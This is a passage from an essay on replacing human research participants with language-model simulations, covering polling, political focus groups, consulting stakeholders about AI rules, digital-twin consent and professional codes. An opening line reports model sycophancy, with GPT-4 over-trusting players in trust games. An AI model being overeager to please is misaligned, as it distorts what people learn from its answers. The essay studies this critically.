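- Bias: models make systematic errors about particular groups. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might make half of all simulated chief executives women, although men ran about 90 percent of Fortune 500 companies in 2024.
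- Sycophancy: models are too eager to please. In trust games, GPT-4 tended to trust other players more than people do.
- Alienness: a model may reach humanlike answers by a process unlike human thinking, which can show up in the details. In one study, the correlations between simulated personality traits were much stronger than those in people.
- Generalization: accuracy on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones. GPT-3, whose training data ended in 2019, reproduced the views that American liberals and conservatives later took on COVID vaccine mandates and masks. But in another study, simulations were poor at predicting what people would pay for unusual flavors of toothpaste.

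All five problems concern accuracy, so a perfectly accurate simulator would have none of them. Anthis and colleagues may be right that researchers can solve them, but that would answer only the first of the two questions.

### What a perfect simulator would leave unsolved

Crockett and Messeri object that simulated participants make findings look more general than they are. According to *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to them, they argue that simulation entrenches psychology's reliance on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, and on tasks removed from everyday context. The reply accepts this criticism of models that replace participants, but argues that models used as tools can make it easier to study a wider range of people, for example by translating questionnaires. Anthis and colleagues add that research with human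 participants has the same narrow focus, partly because researchers in poorer countries lack money for large studies.

A perfect simulator would solve the problem of narrow samples because it would represent a Kenyan farmer as accurately as an American student. The tasks would still be artificial if researchers kept asking the same kinds of questions. Researchers would also need human answers to check that the simulator was perfect. Without them, they couldn't tell from the simulation whether a surprising result was a discovery about people or a mistake by the model.

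Another worry is that researchers may mistake prediction for understanding. Bickley cites a warning by Messeri and Crockett that AI can create "illusions of understanding", and *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists as a fallacy the assumption that a model which matches people also explains them. With a perfect simulator, researchers could change one detail of a simulated person's life at a time and see which details altered the answer, which no human experiment allows. This would help a great deal in explaining people's answers, but researchers would still have to build the explanation themselves.

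Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with simulations conflicts with three research values: representing participants' interests, including them in decisions, and gaining the understanding that comes from dealing with them directly. A perfect simulator that could hold a conversation might provide much of that understanding. It could also report people's interests accurately, which today's models often fail to do for minorities. But it couldn't include those people in decisions. Someone whose husband can always predict her vote still wants to cast it herself, and a perfect forecast of an election doesn't put anyone in office. The need for inclusion is the strongest reason to say that groups have a right to speak for themselves, because it applies even when nobody misrepresents them.

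Anthis and colleagues reply that these are arguments against replacing people entirely, which they have not seen anyone propose. They may be right that no one proposes this for whole fields of research, but Rothschild and colleagues report that some companies already sell "samples" with no human respondents, which would replace people entirely within a single study.

A better reply is that many participants have little influence to lose. A worker who earns a few cents for labeling a tweet has no say in what happens to the label. If a model takes over the task, the worker mainly loses income, a harm that Anthis and colleagues acknowledge. The argument about inclusion is therefore much weaker for annotators than for people an organization consults about a decision that affects them.

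### Measuring opinion and forecasting it

Recht's distinction between forecasting and measuring matters when researchers check a result. A ballot count will eventually show whether an election forecast was right, but nobody counts the people who would vote for a candidate today. A simulated estimate of that number can be compared only with a poll, and polls have errors of their own.

Ordinary polls also rely on statistical models, which pollsters use to adjust the answers because few people respond. Recht suspects that these models could predict elections well without any interviews. But interviews make it possible to detect unexpected changes in opinion. If a local scandal turns people against their mayor overnight, a poll the next day can detect the shift, while a model that has only their age, party and education can't.

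A perfect simulator would also detect a change in opinion, but only if someone continually collected information about what people had just heard and experienced. Simulating current opinion perfectly would therefore require monitoring people instead of surveying them, and many people would surely prefer to answer a ten-minute survey.

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy accepts that AI may become better at imitating people's answers but says the core point of polling is to ask real people. This is partly a matter of definition, and a definition can't show that simulated answers are useless. Her more substantial argument is that polls let people tell their leaders what hardships they face and what they want from government. That matters less when a company wants to know which toothpaste will sell. Rothschild and colleagues report that survey researchers have not agreed on when,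 if ever, simulated answers can replace human ones.

### Simulated voters in party politics

Political parties often test ideas in focus groups, which are moderated discussions among about six to ten people. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for when a party may use simulated focus groups. If the party wants to learn how voters make sense of politics together, it needs real people. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views.

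A simulation may be acceptable if the party only wants to compare slogans, depending on how much harm a wrong answer could do and how much data about real voters went into the simulation. An invented persona may be good enough for brainstorming. For the most important decisions, a simulation can suggest what to test, but the party should not act on it without checking with real voters. Novelli's example of such a decision, in Karpas's podcast *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), is whether to join an alliance.

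The polling company Ipsos tried AI personas during the 2024 UK general election. Its *Marginal Moments* reports that after reading statements by local candidates, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not preferred before. Real voters probably don't change parties so easily, and many never read such statements. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work.

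Human focus groups are a weak standard of comparison. They attract people with free time, one or two participants may dominate, and party factions sometimes leak the findings that suit them. Cheap simulations could make this last problem worse by enabling what Novelli and colleagues call "results shopping", or repeating a study until it gives the desired answer. If a slogan has a one-in-five chance of winning any single simulated group by luck, a faction that runs ten groups has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one win to show the party leader. Requiring the party to report every run would help more than improving the model.

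Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about leaders who use AI to learn what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. If the simulation is wrong, people may come to believe that their neighbors hold views that few of them hold. A perfect simulator would remove this danger, but it would not give voters the experience of arguing with one another, which sometimes changes their minds.

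### Simulated stakeholders and the rules for AI

AI developers also consult people about how their systems should behave. Agnew and colleagues count *Constitutional AI*, in which a model took over rating harm, among the proposals for replacing people. A model that applies a rule accurately and consistently may be a good substitute for a human rater, but choosing the rule also takes authority, which a model doesn't get from predicting people's answers.

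Suppose a company is deciding how its assistant should talk about disability. It could simulate 1,000 disabled users and learn that most would dislike a proposed rule, which would be useful to know before meeting real users. But the simulated users can't reject the rule, bargain over it or complain in public if the company ignores them. The company writes the questions, decides whom to simulate and can keep the results secret. Even if a perfect simulator predicted that disabled people would demand a meeting, the company could still refuse.

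A defender of simulation could reply that companies make thousands of such decisions and will never consult people about most of them, so a simulated panel is better than none. This is a good argument when the alternative is no consultation. But a cheap panel gives companies an excuse to cancel meetings with real people that they would otherwise have held. A sensible compromise is to use simulations to find likely disagreements, then let real people discuss them, add their own questions and influence the decision.

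### Consent to having a digital twin

Making a digital twin more accurate reduces the risk that it misrepresents a person but increases the risk that it reveals things the person chose not to say. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) gives participants the right to skip any question, but a researcher can put the skipped question to the participant's twin. A perfect simulator would give the answer the participant withheld, so skipping the question would not keep that answer private.

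The Insights Association, a US industry body, concludes in *IA's Code In Action* that most participants probably don't know enough about synthetic participants to give informed consent. It recommends telling them, at a minimum, that researchers may use their data in additional studies. That seems too little, because someone who agrees to "additional studies" may expect researchers to reanalyze their answers, not to build a twin that answers new questions on their behalf.

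How easily a person's data can be withdrawn depends on how researchers built the twin. The ICC/ESOMAR *International Code* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce and the research association ESOMAR, lets people withdraw at any time. Researchers must then delete the person's data if this is feasible and doesn't compromise earlier results. When a twin is just a prompt containing an interview, deleting every copy of the interview deletes the twin. If researchers have trained a model on the interview, removing one person's influence is much harder, and the code may not require it if it isn't feasible. Researchers also can't recall a public dataset once others have downloaded it.

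Limiting access reduces these risks. In the 2024 version of their study, Park and colleagues planned to give open access only to combined answers on a fixed set of tasks. Researchers who wanted individual twins' answers to new questions would have to pass a review. This protects participants better than publishing the interviews would, but it relies on the reviewers to foresee harmful questions. Participants consented only to academic use, and that limit matters more now that investors are interested. The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne reports in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that the researchers' company, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026.

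### What professional rules require

The 2026 AAPOR code, which members amended in June, defines participants as human beings and says researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". It doesn't ban simulation, but researchers who publish results must explain how they generated any simulated responses, report the number of human responses, and make clear when a sample mixes the two. They must also state what they used AI for and how people checked its output, though they can meet this last requirement by saying the information is unknown.

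The ICC/ESOMAR code requires researchers to tell clients whenever they use synthetic data or personas, and to state how much human oversight there was. In published findings, researchers have to disclose synthetic data only if it played a "significant role". The code binds members of ESOMAR and of other associations that adopt it, so a start-up outside these associations can ignore it. Other organizations can still refuse to use the start-up's results. FiftyPlusOne, for example, has a policy of not collecting synthetic polls.

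Rules for academic research are less specific. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells authors to describe in their methods section any use of AI to collect or analyze data, which would cover simulated participants. In the United States, ethics boards review research on human subjects. Federal rules define these as living people whom researchers interact with, or whose identifiable private information they obtain, use or generate. Research with an invented persona doesn't meet this definition, but research with a twin of a named person does, arguably even when the researcher only asks the twin new questions, because its answers may count as generated private information. A researcher who builds twins from a public dataset without names may not need a review, even though the twins represent real people.
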